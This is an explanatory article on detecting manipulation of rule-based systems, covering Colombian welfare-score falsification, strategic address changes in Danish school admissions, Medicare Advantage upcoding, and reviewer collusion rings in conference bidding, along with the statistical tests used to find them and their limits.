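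In their second check, Camacho and Conover looked for copied answers. For each municipality and month, they counted the families whose scores on all four parts matched those of at least one other family there. They then flagged the repeated answers in the municipalities and months where the share of such families was in the top fifth, which covered about 415,000 people. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of those in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

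One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods but were recorded with the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Every record listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Families copying from their neighbours are very unlikely to have produced this pattern, and the staff almost certainly noticed it.

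The total of 415,000 should be treated with more caution than this one case, because a rule that flags the top fifth will always flag somebody, even in a census with no cheating. Poor families in similar houses will also sometimes give the same answers, so an operator should first find out how often this happens where nobody has a reason to cheat. The records from before 1998 can serve as this baseline. Duplicates are most suspicious when they also share a date and a clerk, or when they appear suddenly after the release of a formula.

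Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. Even if all 415,000 flagged people had false scores, the search for repeated answers would have found only about one in seven of them. The rest presumably had their answers altered one family at a time.

### Ruling out other explanations

Camacho and Conover tested three explanations for the jump other than cheating. The first was the scoring formula. Some scores can arise from more combinations of answers than others, so a poorly designed formula could make scores pile up without any cheating. They worked through the roughly 16 billion possible combinations and found no jump at 47 or anywhere else.

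The second was Colombia's 1999 recession, which pushed more families into poverty. To test this, Camacho and Conover applied the SISBEN formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which a low score brought no benefit. The distribution of those scores was smooth at the cut-off of 47 in all three years. By 2003, the census scores had shifted well below the survey scores, and their distribution dropped sharply at the cut-off. This is probably the paper's most convincing comparison, because it applies the same formula to the same population without the incentive to cheat.

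The third was a change in who got interviewed. If municipalities had started with richer neighbourhoods and moved on to poorer ones, scores would have fallen over time. But the number of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady apart from the election peaks, and the municipalities that interviewed later were not significantly poorer. In one large municipality with a sharp jump, the blocks interviewed later looked no worse off in the 1993 population census than those interviewed earlier.

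Neither a recession nor better targeting would explain why the number of families drops abruptly between scores of 47 and 48, because either would shift the whole distribution towards lower scores. Any explanation other than falsification also has to account for why the drop is at that point and why it appeared in 1998.

Some evidence also fits the idea that mayors were buying votes. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close. One standard deviation more competition went with a jump about 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no such link in other months of the same year or in the same months a year earlier. The main estimate rests on only 132 observations, though, so the evidence about motive is much weaker than the evidence that somebody changed the scores.

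For the second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for a score just under the cut-off, but a family can still guess that reporting fewer possessions will help. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulated the new census too.

### Address changes before a Danish deadline

When a Danish high school has too many applicants, it admits those who live nearest, so its cut-off depends on who else applies, unlike Colombia's fixed cut-off of 47. A family can't know in advance exactly how close it needs to be, and it can use only the addresses that relatives or friends will lend it. False addresses therefore need not cluster just inside the cut-off distance. But all applicants face the same 1 March deadline, so Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues looked for a cluster of address changes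 around that date.

Until 2011, the committees that assigned students had only vague instructions to consider distance. From 2012, they had to rank applicants by travel time, which families could calculate. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared municipalities where demand for high schools was in the top quarter with all the others. Before the reform, the share of applicants who changed address between October and the deadline was almost the same in both groups. Afterwards, the share was higher in the high-demand group, mostly because of address changes in the last month before the deadline.

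Moves increased only among students who moved alone, not among those who moved with at least one other member of their household. We would expect this pattern if parents were registering children at other people's homes, and about half of the extra moves were to a relative's address. There was no similar increase among students two years away from applying, which counts against a general change in moving habits. Families were also not just bringing forward moves they would have made before school started in August.

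The increase was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, among the fifth of applicants who lived farthest from their first-choice school and so had the most to gain from a different address. The nearest fifth showed no increase. At some popular schools, more than one student in ten had apparently moved for strategic reasons.

To find out who lost places, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues had to guess which moves were false. They estimated, for example, that about 70% of moves were strategic among sons of parents with above-average income and education, compared with 6% among sons of parents who were below average on both. They used such probabilities to pick false movers at random, and repeated this 150 times. On average, 26% of the applicants who did not get into their first-choice school had lost out to someone with a false address, meaning that they lived closer to the school than that person's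 original home.

The share who would have got in if everyone had been honest may be lower than 26%, because several rejected applicants can have the same complaint about a single seat. To estimate it, the researchers returned the false movers to their old addresses and reran the whole allocation. The students who gained from this ended up with classmates whose earlier grades were 0.19 standard deviations higher. Their parents earned about $58,000 on average, compared with $63,000 for the parents of students who lost. They still earned more than the parents of students whom the change did not affect, so the applicants directly harmed by the false moves were mostly not the poorest in the country.

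In 2018, Copenhagen began putting a minor's change of address on hold until the parents sent convincing evidence, such as a lease or proof of moving costs. The drop that followed, about 0.8 percentage points in and around the city, probably overstates the number of false moves a little, because some families who had really moved may have given up on the paperwork or missed the deadline while their case was pending. The checks also took a lot of work, and a caseworker told the researchers that the office came under considerable time pressure.

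An operator without the staff for such checks can look for address changes after admission. *Strategic residential location choice how parents game priorities* (2025) reports that some parents register a child at another address a few months before applying to a school and change it back after the child has enrolled. A student who returns to the old address soon after getting a place is a better candidate for an audit than one who only moved before the deadline. This check comes too late to stop the first allocation, and it works only if the log keeps every address with its dates.

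### When the density test fails

Rounding can produce a jump at the cut-off even when nobody has lied. Suppose a benefit goes to families with incomes of $20,000 or less, and many people report their income to the nearest thousand. Everyone who rounds to $20,000 counts as eligible, so the test gives a false positive for manipulation. An operator can compare the number of people reporting $20,000 with the numbers reporting $15,000 and $25,000, which are just as likely to result from rounding but give no advantage to someone falsifying their income.

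Whole-number scores cause a related problem, because the operator can't look arbitrarily close to the cut-off. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) proposes a test for such scores, comparing the number of cases exactly at the threshold with the number a smooth pattern would imply. For example, if the counts at three neighbouring scores lie on a straight line, the middle score should have a third of the total. If 600 people score 46, 47 or 48, about 200 should score 47. A count of 260 would be 5.2 standard deviations too high. The test assumes the true frequencies are smooth, so it doesn't solve the problem of people preferring round numbers.

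Many rules use more than one input. If a benefit requires both low income and low savings, the cut-off is a boundary with two edges rather than a single point, and families can cheat along either edge. An operator could measure each family's distance from the boundary and run the ordinary single-cut-off test on those distances. But this adds up the jumps along the whole boundary, so a surplus of eligible families in one place can cancel a shortage in another. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) avoids the cancellation by reversing the sign of the distance wherever the local jump is negative, so that all the jumps add up in the same direction. The operator should work out the signs from one half of the cases and run the test on the other half, because otherwise random bumps will add up to an apparent jump.

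The same cancellation can happen at a single cut-off if people push scores both ways. McCrary imagines teachers who grade a test that decides who must go to summer school. They fail some students who just passed but would benefit from the classes, and pass an equal number who just failed but would be harmed by them, so the number on each side of the cut-off stays the same. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) sets out the extra assumption about manipulation that the density test needs to detect it. This is usually a minor worry for benefits, since few families want to look richer than they are. It matters more where staff have their own views about who deserves help, or take bribes to favour some applicants and must refuse others to stay within a quota.

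The test also works poorly when participants can influence their score but not control it exactly. A student who cheats on part of an exam may gain about ten points without knowing what her final score will be, so her false score is as likely to land well past the cut-off as just past it. Economists developed these tests mostly to check whether people on the two sides of a cut-off are comparable, and such imprecise manipulation is often harmless for that purpose. It still matters to an operator, because the student takes a place she isn't entitled to.

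Conversely, participants with precise control may be changing their real circumstances. In another of McCrary's examples, workers cut their hours to get below the income limit for a training programme. Their incomes really are lower, so the jump at the limit is genuine but no input is false. Only a check of the facts can distinguish such cases from falsified inputs.

A density test at the cut-off does not detect false scores far from it. The 45,000 people in Colombia with a score of 31 were 16 points below the cut-off of 47, so the test would have missed them. The search for repeated answers found them easily, but only because whoever entered the data had not tried to vary the answers.

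A more careful cheat could try to defeat both checks by spreading the false scores out, but each lowered score also leaves a gap where the true one was. Suppose an office takes 100 families from each of the 18 points above the cut-off and adds 100 to each of the 18 points below. The false scores are evenly spread, but the density still drops by 200 families per point at the cut-off. To hide the drop, the office would have to leave alone most families just above the line and give scores well below it to families from much higher up. That requires bigger lies about each family, such as several missing appliances and a lower level of schooling instead of one dirt floor, and an investigator who visits the home is more likely to notice them.

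## Ranking participants by how likely they are to be gaming

A density test needs a cut-off, and some systems don't have one. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover more than half of the people eligible for Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government's payment for each member rises with the illnesses the insurer reports. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives an example in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). An insurer would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it had also reported vascular disease. Almost any added diagnosis can raise the payment, so false diagnoses don't cluster around a particular score.

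An insurer that reports a lot of illness may be gaming, or may have sicker members. Hospitals pose the same problem because insurers pay them more for severe cases, and Crespin (2024) points out that exaggeration can distort payments even when it falls short of fraud. Auditors can find out which explanation is right by reading medical records, but 164 organizations offer Medicare Advantage plans, so someone has to decide which to audit first.

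### A model of strategic reporting

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model a participant that decides what share of its cases to report as having some condition. It chooses the reported rate r that maximizes

R(r) − λ × c(r − t),

where t is the true rate, R is the payout and c is the cost of misreporting. The payout rises with the reported rate, but never at an increasing pace. The cost is zero for an honest report and climbs more and more steeply as the report moves away from the truth. The deterrence parameter, λ, measures how heavily that cost weighs on the participant, so those with a low λ game the most. All participants share the same R and c, but each has its own λ and t.

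In the simplest version, R(r) = r and c(x) = x². The participant raises its report until a further increase would cost as much as it earns, which happens when 1 = 2λ(r − t), or

r = t + 1/(2λ).

Chang and colleagues apply this to two insurers:

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Reported rate | 0.10 | about 0.14 |
| Lowest λ that fits the report | 5 | 3.66 |

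Insurer 1 reports twice as much illness as its members have, while insurer 2 exaggerates by about a seventh. But the government sees only the reported rates, not the true ones. A reported rate of 0.10 is consistent with a λ of 5 if none of the members are ill, 10 if 5% are, and 50 if 9% are. If exactly 10% are ill, the report is honest and λ has no upper limit. The government can therefore work out only the lowest possible λ, which here is 1/(2r), where r is the reported rate.

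Ranking the insurers by that lower bound gets the order wrong, because insurer 2 has the smaller bound and so looks like the worse offender. The bound always falls as the reported rate rises, so ranking by it amounts to accusing whichever insurer reports the most illness.

### Comparing participants on the same cases

The government could rank the insurers correctly if it knew what each would have reported for the other's members. In the example, insurer 2 would have reported a rate of about 0.067 for insurer 1's members, below the 0.10 that insurer 1 reported. Chang and colleagues prove that when two participants face the same population, the one that reports the higher rate always has the lower λ. The true rate affects both reports, so the government doesn't need to know it to rank the insurers.

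Nobody can observe what an insurer would have reported for people it doesn't cover, but an analyst can estimate it from similar people it does cover. Take two invented insurers with 1,000 members each:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Members under 75 | 800, of whom it reports 20% as diabetic | 200, of whom it reports 12% |
| Members 75 and over | 200, of whom it reports 40% | 800, of whom it reports 32% |
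| All members | 24% | 28% |

B reports diabetes in a larger share of its members than A does (28% versus 24%), but only because B's members are older. Applying B's rate for each age group to A's members would give 16%, compared with the 24% A reported. Applying A's rates to B's members would give 36%, compared with the 28% B reported. Both comparisons rank A above B for an audit.

To account for other characteristics as well as age, the analyst fits a statistical model that predicts each report from the member's characteristics and insurer. The analyst then changes the insurer, predicts again and averages the change in the predictions. Repeating this for every pair of insurers gives a full ranking. Errors affect the ranking only if they reverse a comparison. If every estimated difference is accurate to within two percentage points, any two insurers that truly differ by more than that will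 be in the right order. The operator should treat closer pairs as ties.

### The blind spot of outlier detection

A more common way to look for fraud without audit results is outlier detection, which searches for unusual cases. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, measures how far each case is from the cases most like it. The operator can average these distances for each participant and audit the participants with the highest averages.

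Ranking participants by how unusual their reports are can work when false reports look different from honest ones, but a false diabetes diagnosis for a 78-year-old looks just like the many true ones. If false diagnoses are common, the detector will treat them as normal. A report of a rare disease will stand out even if it is honest.

Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with 20 participants, each with 500 cases and a known λ. When the participants' populations differed strongly, seven audits chosen by the best-performing causal method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average. Seven audits chosen by a nearest-neighbour detector found 52%, and seven chosen at random would find 35%. Even with the causal method, nearly three of the seven audits on average went to participants outside the worst five.

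The advantage disappeared when the populations were alike. Chang and colleagues scored each method by the share of the worst five it found, averaged over every possible number of audits. The outlier detector scored 0.65 and the same causal method 0.61, a difference well within the variation between runs. Another causal method scored 0.76 in that setting but did worse than the first causal method when the populations differed. An operator without ground truth would have trouble telling which method suits its own data.

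When populations differed most, auditing whoever reported the most did worse than choosing at random, scoring 0.30 against 0.47. This result depends on the simulation giving the healthiest populations to the participants most prone to gaming. If those participants had had the sickest populations, the highest reports would have come from them.

These simulations also met all the method's assumptions by design, including that the analyst could see every characteristic that affected both illness and choice of insurer. They show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often that happens in practice.

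### A weak test on Medicare claims

Chang and colleagues also tried the method on real data. Insurers' claims are not widely available, so they used claims from 2018 and 2019 for a sample of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Everyone in the sample had a claim in 2018. They treated each state's providers as one participant and compared how often each group diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, adjusting for patients' demographics and 2018 diagnoses.

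No one knows the true ranking of the states, so the researchers checked theirs against 104 statistics about state healthcare. They expected for-profit providers to game more. The largest positive correlation was 0.29 (p = 0.036), with the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers run for profit. The next largest was 0.27 (p = 0.053), with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals.

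This is very little support, because with 104 statistics, chance alone should produce two or three positive correlations that pass the usual 5% test, and only one passed. States also don't make decisions themselves, and their providers may have had little to gain. MedPAC notes that traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors and outpatient clinics by procedure, which gives them little financial reason to record extra diagnoses.

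Even with data on insurers, a ranking might mislead if it is based on the wrong diagnosis. MedPAC earlier found that Medicare Advantage insurers reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did, but diabetes with complications far more often. An insurer that upgrades its diabetic patients to the more serious code would therefore look unusually honest in a ranking based on uncomplicated diabetes.

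### Why an honest participant might rank high

Suppose insurer A in the invented example recruits mostly in towns with high obesity rates, and the data don't include weight. Its members could really have more diabetes at every age, which could explain the whole gap between A and B. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can verify the assumption that there are no such unmeasured differences.

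Adjusting for each member's medical history can hide part of the gaming, because the insurer supplied much of that history. If insurer A invented heart disease for some members last year, the model will predict more diagnoses for them this year, and further invented diagnoses will look less suspicious. An operator should therefore prefer characteristics that participants can't easily alter, such as age, laboratory results and deaths. This leaves fewer characteristics to adjust for, so the operator has to balance the risk of missing gaming against the risk of suspecting insurers whose members really are sicker.

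The method also treats all excess reporting as gaming. An insurer that tests every member for diabetes will find real cases that others miss, so it will rank as a worse offender. In a similar dispute over billing software, insurers blame higher costs on the AI tools that healthcare providers use, while the tools' makers blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The number of diagnoses would rise whether a tool found overlooked illnesses or reported ones that patients don't have.

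Some participants can't be compared at all. If one insurer covers only nursing-home residents and its rival covers none, the rival's data can't show what the rival would have reported for them. The model will still produce a number, but it will be guesswork.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much gaming there is. Someone comes first even if everyone is honest, and no one stands out if all 20 participants exaggerate equally. Chang and colleagues work out how an operator could test whether one participant's exaggeration exceeds a set amount. The operator would need limits on the true rate and exact knowledge of how payouts and costs change with the report. They doubt anyone has this knowledge for Medicare, where penalties are so rare that the cost of cheating is unclear.

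A high rank is therefore a reason to audit a participant, not to cut its payments. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to attack participants, and that some of the accused are less able to defend themselves than others. A national insurer can hire statisticians to contest its rank, but a small clinic probably can't. The researchers suggest first running the ranking alongside existing audits without acting on the results, which would also show whether the top-ranked participants have more errors.

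Enache and Rose (2026) propose alternative methods that use the time until a new diagnosis appears to look for possible exaggeration, but they too have tested their methods on simulated data.

### Excess diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

The official estimates of excess diagnosis in Medicare Advantage avoid gamed medical histories by adjusting only for age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether a person lives in an institution. MedPAC assumes that people who are alike in these respects are equally sick on average, whichever form of Medicare they choose. It then divides one ratio by another:

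excess = (insurers' average risk score / traditional Medicare's average risk score) / (the same ratio for scores based on demographics alone).

The risk score sets the payment and depends on demographics and diagnoses. In 2024, among members with a diagnosis history and without kidney failure, the average scores were 1.186 for the insurers and 1.028 for traditional Medicare, a ratio of 1.153. The demographic scores were almost identical, with a ratio of 0.999. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an excess of about 15.4%. New members' scores don't depend on diagnoses, so MedPAC counts them as having no excess, which lowers the overall figure to 14.7%.

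By law, the government cuts every insurer's scores by at least 5.9% to compensate. For 2026, MedPAC projects that scores will be about 10% too high before the cut and 4% after it, which will cost $22 billion. The excess has shrunk because a new payment formula, phased in from 2024, removed or limited many diagnoses that insurers reported unusually often. MedPAC attributes a larger sum, $57 billion, to insurers' tendency to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, even before any effort to manage their care.

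Doctors in traditional Medicare leave out some real illnesses, so even an insurer that records every illness correctly will have an excess. The $22 billion is therefore not an estimate of fraud, and MedPAC says the available data often can't separate thorough recording from false recording. Although this distinction matters a great deal for accusing a particular insurer of gaming, it hardly matters for setting payments, because the formula bases its prices on traditional Medicare's incomplete records and so overpays an insurer whose records are complete.

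The assumption of equal sickness is the weak point. Adding race and the original reason for joining Medicare changed MedPAC's estimates by less than one percentage point, but those are only demographics. A study by Oseran and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, provides better evidence from laboratory data and medical records. It found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. In the data that set payments, however, Kronick and colleagues found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes really was more common among the insurers' members, so some of the excess may be genuine.

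There is also evidence that people who choose Medicare Advantage start out healthier, in which case MedPAC's method understates the excess. Newhouse and colleagues found that, among people new to Medicare, those who chose Medicare Advantage had a 30% lower adjusted death rate in their first year. A white paper by the data company Inovalon found instead that people who chose it were sicker beforehand, although MedPAC notes that this conflicts with earlier research, some of it by Inovalon's own researchers.

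### The insurers' reply

AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, argued that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had effectively rebutted MedPAC by keeping the cut at 5.9%. This is weak evidence on its own, because CMS has never imposed more than the legal minimum. But the estimate AHIP disputed did turn out to be too high. MedPAC had put the excess for 2025 at 16% before the cut and now puts it at 12%, mainly because of the first data from the new formula and slower growth in scores.

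An analysis by CMS officials posed a more serious challenge. Buck (2026), in a memo titled *MedPAC* for the lobby group Better Medicare Alliance, cites it as showing an excess of only 1.5–2%. In a Health Affairs podcast (2026), the economist Ben Ippolito explains that the officials asked what would have happened in 2022 if the new formula had already been in force. Their low figure also relies on other policies, so comparing it with MedPAC's 10%, which is the excess before any cut, is misleading.

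The officials' question has a similar answer when worked out from MedPAC's own numbers. MedPAC estimates that the excess in 2022 was about 17%, and that the new formula would have lowered it by roughly 8 percentage points, to 9%. The 5.9% cut that the law requires would then leave an excess of less than 3% (1.09 × 0.941 ≈ 1.026). Most of the apparent disagreement therefore seems to come from comparing different years and different stages of the calculation.

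Ippolito mainly criticises the officials for holding insurers' behaviour fixed, although insurers adapt every time the rules change. MedPAC's projection for 2026 has a similar weakness because it does not explicitly allow for insurers learning which diagnoses the new formula rewards, so both estimates could be too low.

### From a national excess to particular insurers

Insurers differ widely from the national average. Among the ten largest organizations in 2024, MedPAC found scores ranging from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. A flat cut of 5.9% leaves the lowest about 13% below that level and the highest about 13% above it. The cut therefore penalizes insurers that report little and lets those that report the most keep much of their gain.

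Reading these figures as a ranking of gaming would be risky. Differences in health may average out across millions of people but are less likely to within one insurer, which may recruit in a sicker region or specialize in certain patients. MedPAC leaves plans for people with particular chronic conditions out of this comparison. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) adjusts for differences in members' health and still finds a wide spread, from 3.4% to 12.7% among the eight largest insurers, but its data are from 2014.

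An insurer's rank can also depend on which diagnoses count. MedPAC describes three organizations whose 2024 excess was between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old formula, but 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% under the new one. An operator should compute the ranking under more than one set of diagnoses before auditing the insurers at the top.

Recording where each diagnosis came from gives auditors a more specific lead. Insurers pay staff to search medical charts for illnesses that doctors left off their claims, and they also collect diagnoses through health questionnaires and home visits. MedPAC looked for diagnoses that appeared only in these sources, with no record that a doctor or hospital treated the condition that year. These diagnoses accounted for about $34 billion of payments in 2023 and about half of the total excess. Diagnoses worth thousands of dollars that led to no care are a good place to start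 an audit, although some of these illnesses are probably real but untreated.

The audits check whether the medical record supports each diagnosis. Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, reports that federal auditors found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at two plans. Such audits can catch invented illnesses, but they don't measure MedPAC's excess. An insurer that searches every chart and reports only what it can document would pass, even though it would be paid more than traditional Medicare's records would justify.

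## Finding groups that coordinate their bids

A ranking of insurers can expose one that exaggerates on its own, but the members of a colluding group may each behave normally. Large computer science conferences, for example, recruit authors as reviewers and ask each reviewer to bid on papers by stating which ones she would like to review. It isn't unusual for a researcher to bid on eight papers in her field, or for the author of one of those papers to bid on a paper the researcher wrote. If the two have agreed to give each other high scores, only the connection between their bids could reveal it, so tests that examine one reviewer at a time, including outlier detection, will miss it.

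### How bids decide who reviews a paper

Assignment software gives every pair of reviewer and paper a score, then chooses the assignment with the highest total score that respects everyone's workload. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, explain the formula that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used for a conference with 22,495 papers. A text model first rates how well the paper matches the reviewer's past work, from 0 to 1. The software then raises this rating to a power b that depends on the bid:

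score = (text rating)^b,

where b is 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing".

A reviewer with a text rating of 0.3 who bids "eager" gets a score of 0.3^0.25 ≈ 0.74, so she outranks a colleague with a rating of 0.7 who didn't bid. She can improve her chances of getting the paper by bidding "not willing" on the other papers in her field, since that bid turns even a rating of 0.7 into a score of about 0.0008.

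Bids have a large effect on which reviewers are assigned to a paper. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from AAAI's 2021 conference, where 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. The organizers roughly estimated that 79.3% of those assignments might not have happened without the bid.

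In a collusion ring, members tell each other which papers they wrote, bid eagerly on each other's papers and review them favourably. Earlier research assumed that the members were colleagues, but *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers look for strangers to trade bids with. In August, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received reports and evidence of such coordination for its next conference.

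Xing and Brian estimate in a simulation that a two-person deal raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded in a more elaborate way, 70 honest papers lost their places, yet the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002 standard deviations. The displaced papers and their replacements were all close to the acceptance threshold. An operator who monitors only average quality would therefore miss the collusion.

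### Searching the bids for dense groups

Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether software can find a collusion ring from bids and authorship alone. They drew a network with an arrow from each reviewer to every other reviewer whose paper they had bid on. A group's density is the number of arrows among its members divided by the number possible, which is 90 for a group of ten.

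The researchers used two datasets. One had real bids from a 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, although they had to reconstruct who wrote each paper from declared conflicts of interest. The other had 2,446 published papers and 2,483 reviewers, with artificial bids. They treated all original bids as honest, then picked authors at random to form a ring and added bids among them until the ring reached a chosen density.

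They tried several existing methods for finding suspicious groups, including these:

- Densest-subgraph search picks the group with the most arrows per member.
- Quasi-clique search picks the group whose arrows most exceed a third of the possible number.
- TellTail, which has found fake followers on Twitter, compares a group's two-way links with the number expected if links formed at random.
- Fraudar, designed for fake product reviews, looks for reviewers who concentrate on the same papers and gives popular papers less weight.

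Densest-subgraph search did very badly because it kept returning groups that were far too large. For example, a ring of 10 who all bid on each other's papers has 9 arrows per member. An honest research community of 200, each of whom bids on papers by 10 other members, has 10 arrows per member, so the algorithm returns the community instead.

TellTail reliably found large, dense rings in the real bids. But when 10 colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no method's flagged group overlapped the true ring by more than 31% on average. Overlap is the number of reviewers in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If a method flags 10 people and 5 of them are colluders, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. No group of 10 honest reviewers was this dense in either dataset, so a perfect search might have succeeded where these methods failed. For smaller or less dense rings, some honest groups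 have the same pattern, and no method could distinguish them from colluders by density alone.

Rings that escaped detection got their own members assigned to review up to 30% of their papers in the first dataset and up to 24% in the second. The 30% figure comes from rings of 16 members, for which random assignment would give about 7%. In the first dataset, up to 54% of ring members had at least one paper reviewed by another member of their ring.

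These results probably make detection look easier than it is in one respect, because members of a real ring are likely to work in the same field and would have bid on some of each other's papers anyway. But the detectors could not use text ratings, which might have revealed eager bids on papers far from a reviewer's expertise.

### The same conference with and without collusion

In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated rings whose members do share a field. They built a conference with 100 artificial papers and 140 reviewers, 92 of whom were also authors. Each reviewer was played by a language model given a real researcher's publication record. The researchers ran the conference with everyone honest, then again with about 18 or 47 of those 92 colluding in rings of two or three. Colluders targeted a partner's paper only if it was among the 20 that best matched their own expertise.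 Papers, expertise and assignment rules stayed the same, so comparing the runs could show what collusion changed.

| | Honest | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Target papers reviewed by a ring partner | 28–30% | 72–77% |
| Average score across the conference (out of 10) | 4.34 | 4.47 with 18 colluders, 4.72 with 47 |
| Papers in both the reviewers' and an independent grader's top 30 | 23.0 | 22.3 with 18 colluders, 22.9 with 47 |

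Colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers of the same papers did. With three reviews per paper, this raised a captured paper's average by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the design. A one-step stronger bid usually added 2 to the assignment score, while the expertise rating could add at most 1, so bids nearly always outweighed expertise. The researchers also told some colluders to score target papers above 6 and the rest to give the highest score that still seemed plausible. The two-point gap therefore comes mostly from the instructions and isn't an estimate of what human colluders do.

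With 18 colluders among the 140 reviewers, a simplified densest-subgraph search flagged 89 people, including 16 of the colluders. In the honest run, where nobody colluded, it had flagged 17 of the same 18 people because they shared a field of research.

When Zhou and colleagues kept only the strongest bids, TellTail flagged about four reviewers, of whom three were colluders. This is a much better lead for an investigator, but it missed the other 15 colluders. The test also relied on knowing that colluders always use the strongest bid, and a ring that learned of this could switch to the second-strongest. Each method returns only one group, although the simulated conference had at least eight rings.

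### Joining bids, assignments and reviews

Zhou and colleagues argue that an investigator should follow a suspicious pair of reviewers through the whole process, checking whether they bid on each other's papers more eagerly than their expertise would predict, got those papers unusually often, and then scored them far higher than the other reviewers did.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 pairs of reviewers review each other's papers and 20 of the pairs are colluding. An honest reviewer scores the partner's paper at least two points above the other reviewers 10% of the time, and a colluder does so 60% of the time. If the operator flags only pairs in which both reviewers do this, it will flag about 10 honest pairs and 7 colluding ones. About 42% of the flagged pairs are colluding, compared with 2% of all pairs, but the operator misses 13 of the 20 colluding pairs. The calculation assumes that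 the two scores in each pair are independent. Honest reviewers from the same school of thought may like each other's work, which would add false alarms.

Combining the evidence can also make collusion harder to hide. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a detector of two-way bidding found colluders more easily when they hid their target bids among many ordinary ones. Its F1, which combines the share of colluders found with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.156 to 0.322. That was the best result of any detector they tried, though a perfect detector would score 1.

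Review scores can also provide evidence of collusion without any bid data. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) delete a suspected group's reviews and recalculate which papers would be accepted. They repeat this for random groups of the same size, and flag the suspected group if it loses many more of its own accepted papers than the random groups do. They also test whether the group pushed down outsiders' scores and whether reviewers disagreed unusually about its papers. In simulations based on a 2021 machine learning conference, the combined tests detected most kinds of rings with about 20 or more members, and each test raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

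Rings of two or three would be far too small for this method to detect. The false alarm rate also comes from randomly drawn honest groups. Specialists in one field may honestly favour the same kind of work, so the rate for real research communities could be higher.

AAAI's plan for its next conference combines prevention with this kind of check. The software cannot assign two reviewers to each other's papers in the main rounds if both bid on them, and it heavily penalizes such swaps even without bids. The program committee will then audit the reviews in any remaining swaps for unusual or unsupported scores. This seems a sensible use of weak evidence, because a swap leads only to a closer look at the reviews. A false accusation could ruin a researcher's reputation, and Jecmen and colleagues insist that a conference investigate thoroughly by hand before acting against anyone.

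### Randomising the assignment

A ban on swaps lowered the total assignment score at AAAI's 2021 conference by only 0.01%. But three colluders can avoid the ban if Ann reviews Bob's paper, Bob reviews Carl's and Carl reviews Ann's. A pair can also trade favours across two conferences. Xing and Brian found that even for pairs within one conference, the ban reduced a colluder's chance of getting the partner's paper only from 31% to 26%, because it still allows one partner to review the other's paper.

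Randomised assignment works against rings of any shape. The operator sets a cap, such as 50%, on the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The software finds the probabilities that give the highest expected score under that cap, then draws the assignment at random using them. With a 50% cap, a colluder with a perfect text rating and the strongest bid still has at most a 50% chance of getting a partner's paper. The cap holds even if she also manipulated her text rating, for example by editing her list of publications.

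A cap sometimes denies honest reviewers their best match too. On data from a 2018 machine learning conference, Jecmen and colleagues report that a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible score. In its first phase, AAAI's 2026 system kept 97.2%, even with added penalties for swaps and for putting past co-authors on the same paper. It also reduced swaps between reviewers who had bid on each other's papers from 950 to none. A likely reason for the higher score is that a conference with almost 25,000 reviewers has more good substitutes, though the two caps may also have differed.

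These percentages may overstate the real loss. The assignment score includes the bids, so when the lottery breaks up a collusive match, the calculation counts this as a loss of quality.

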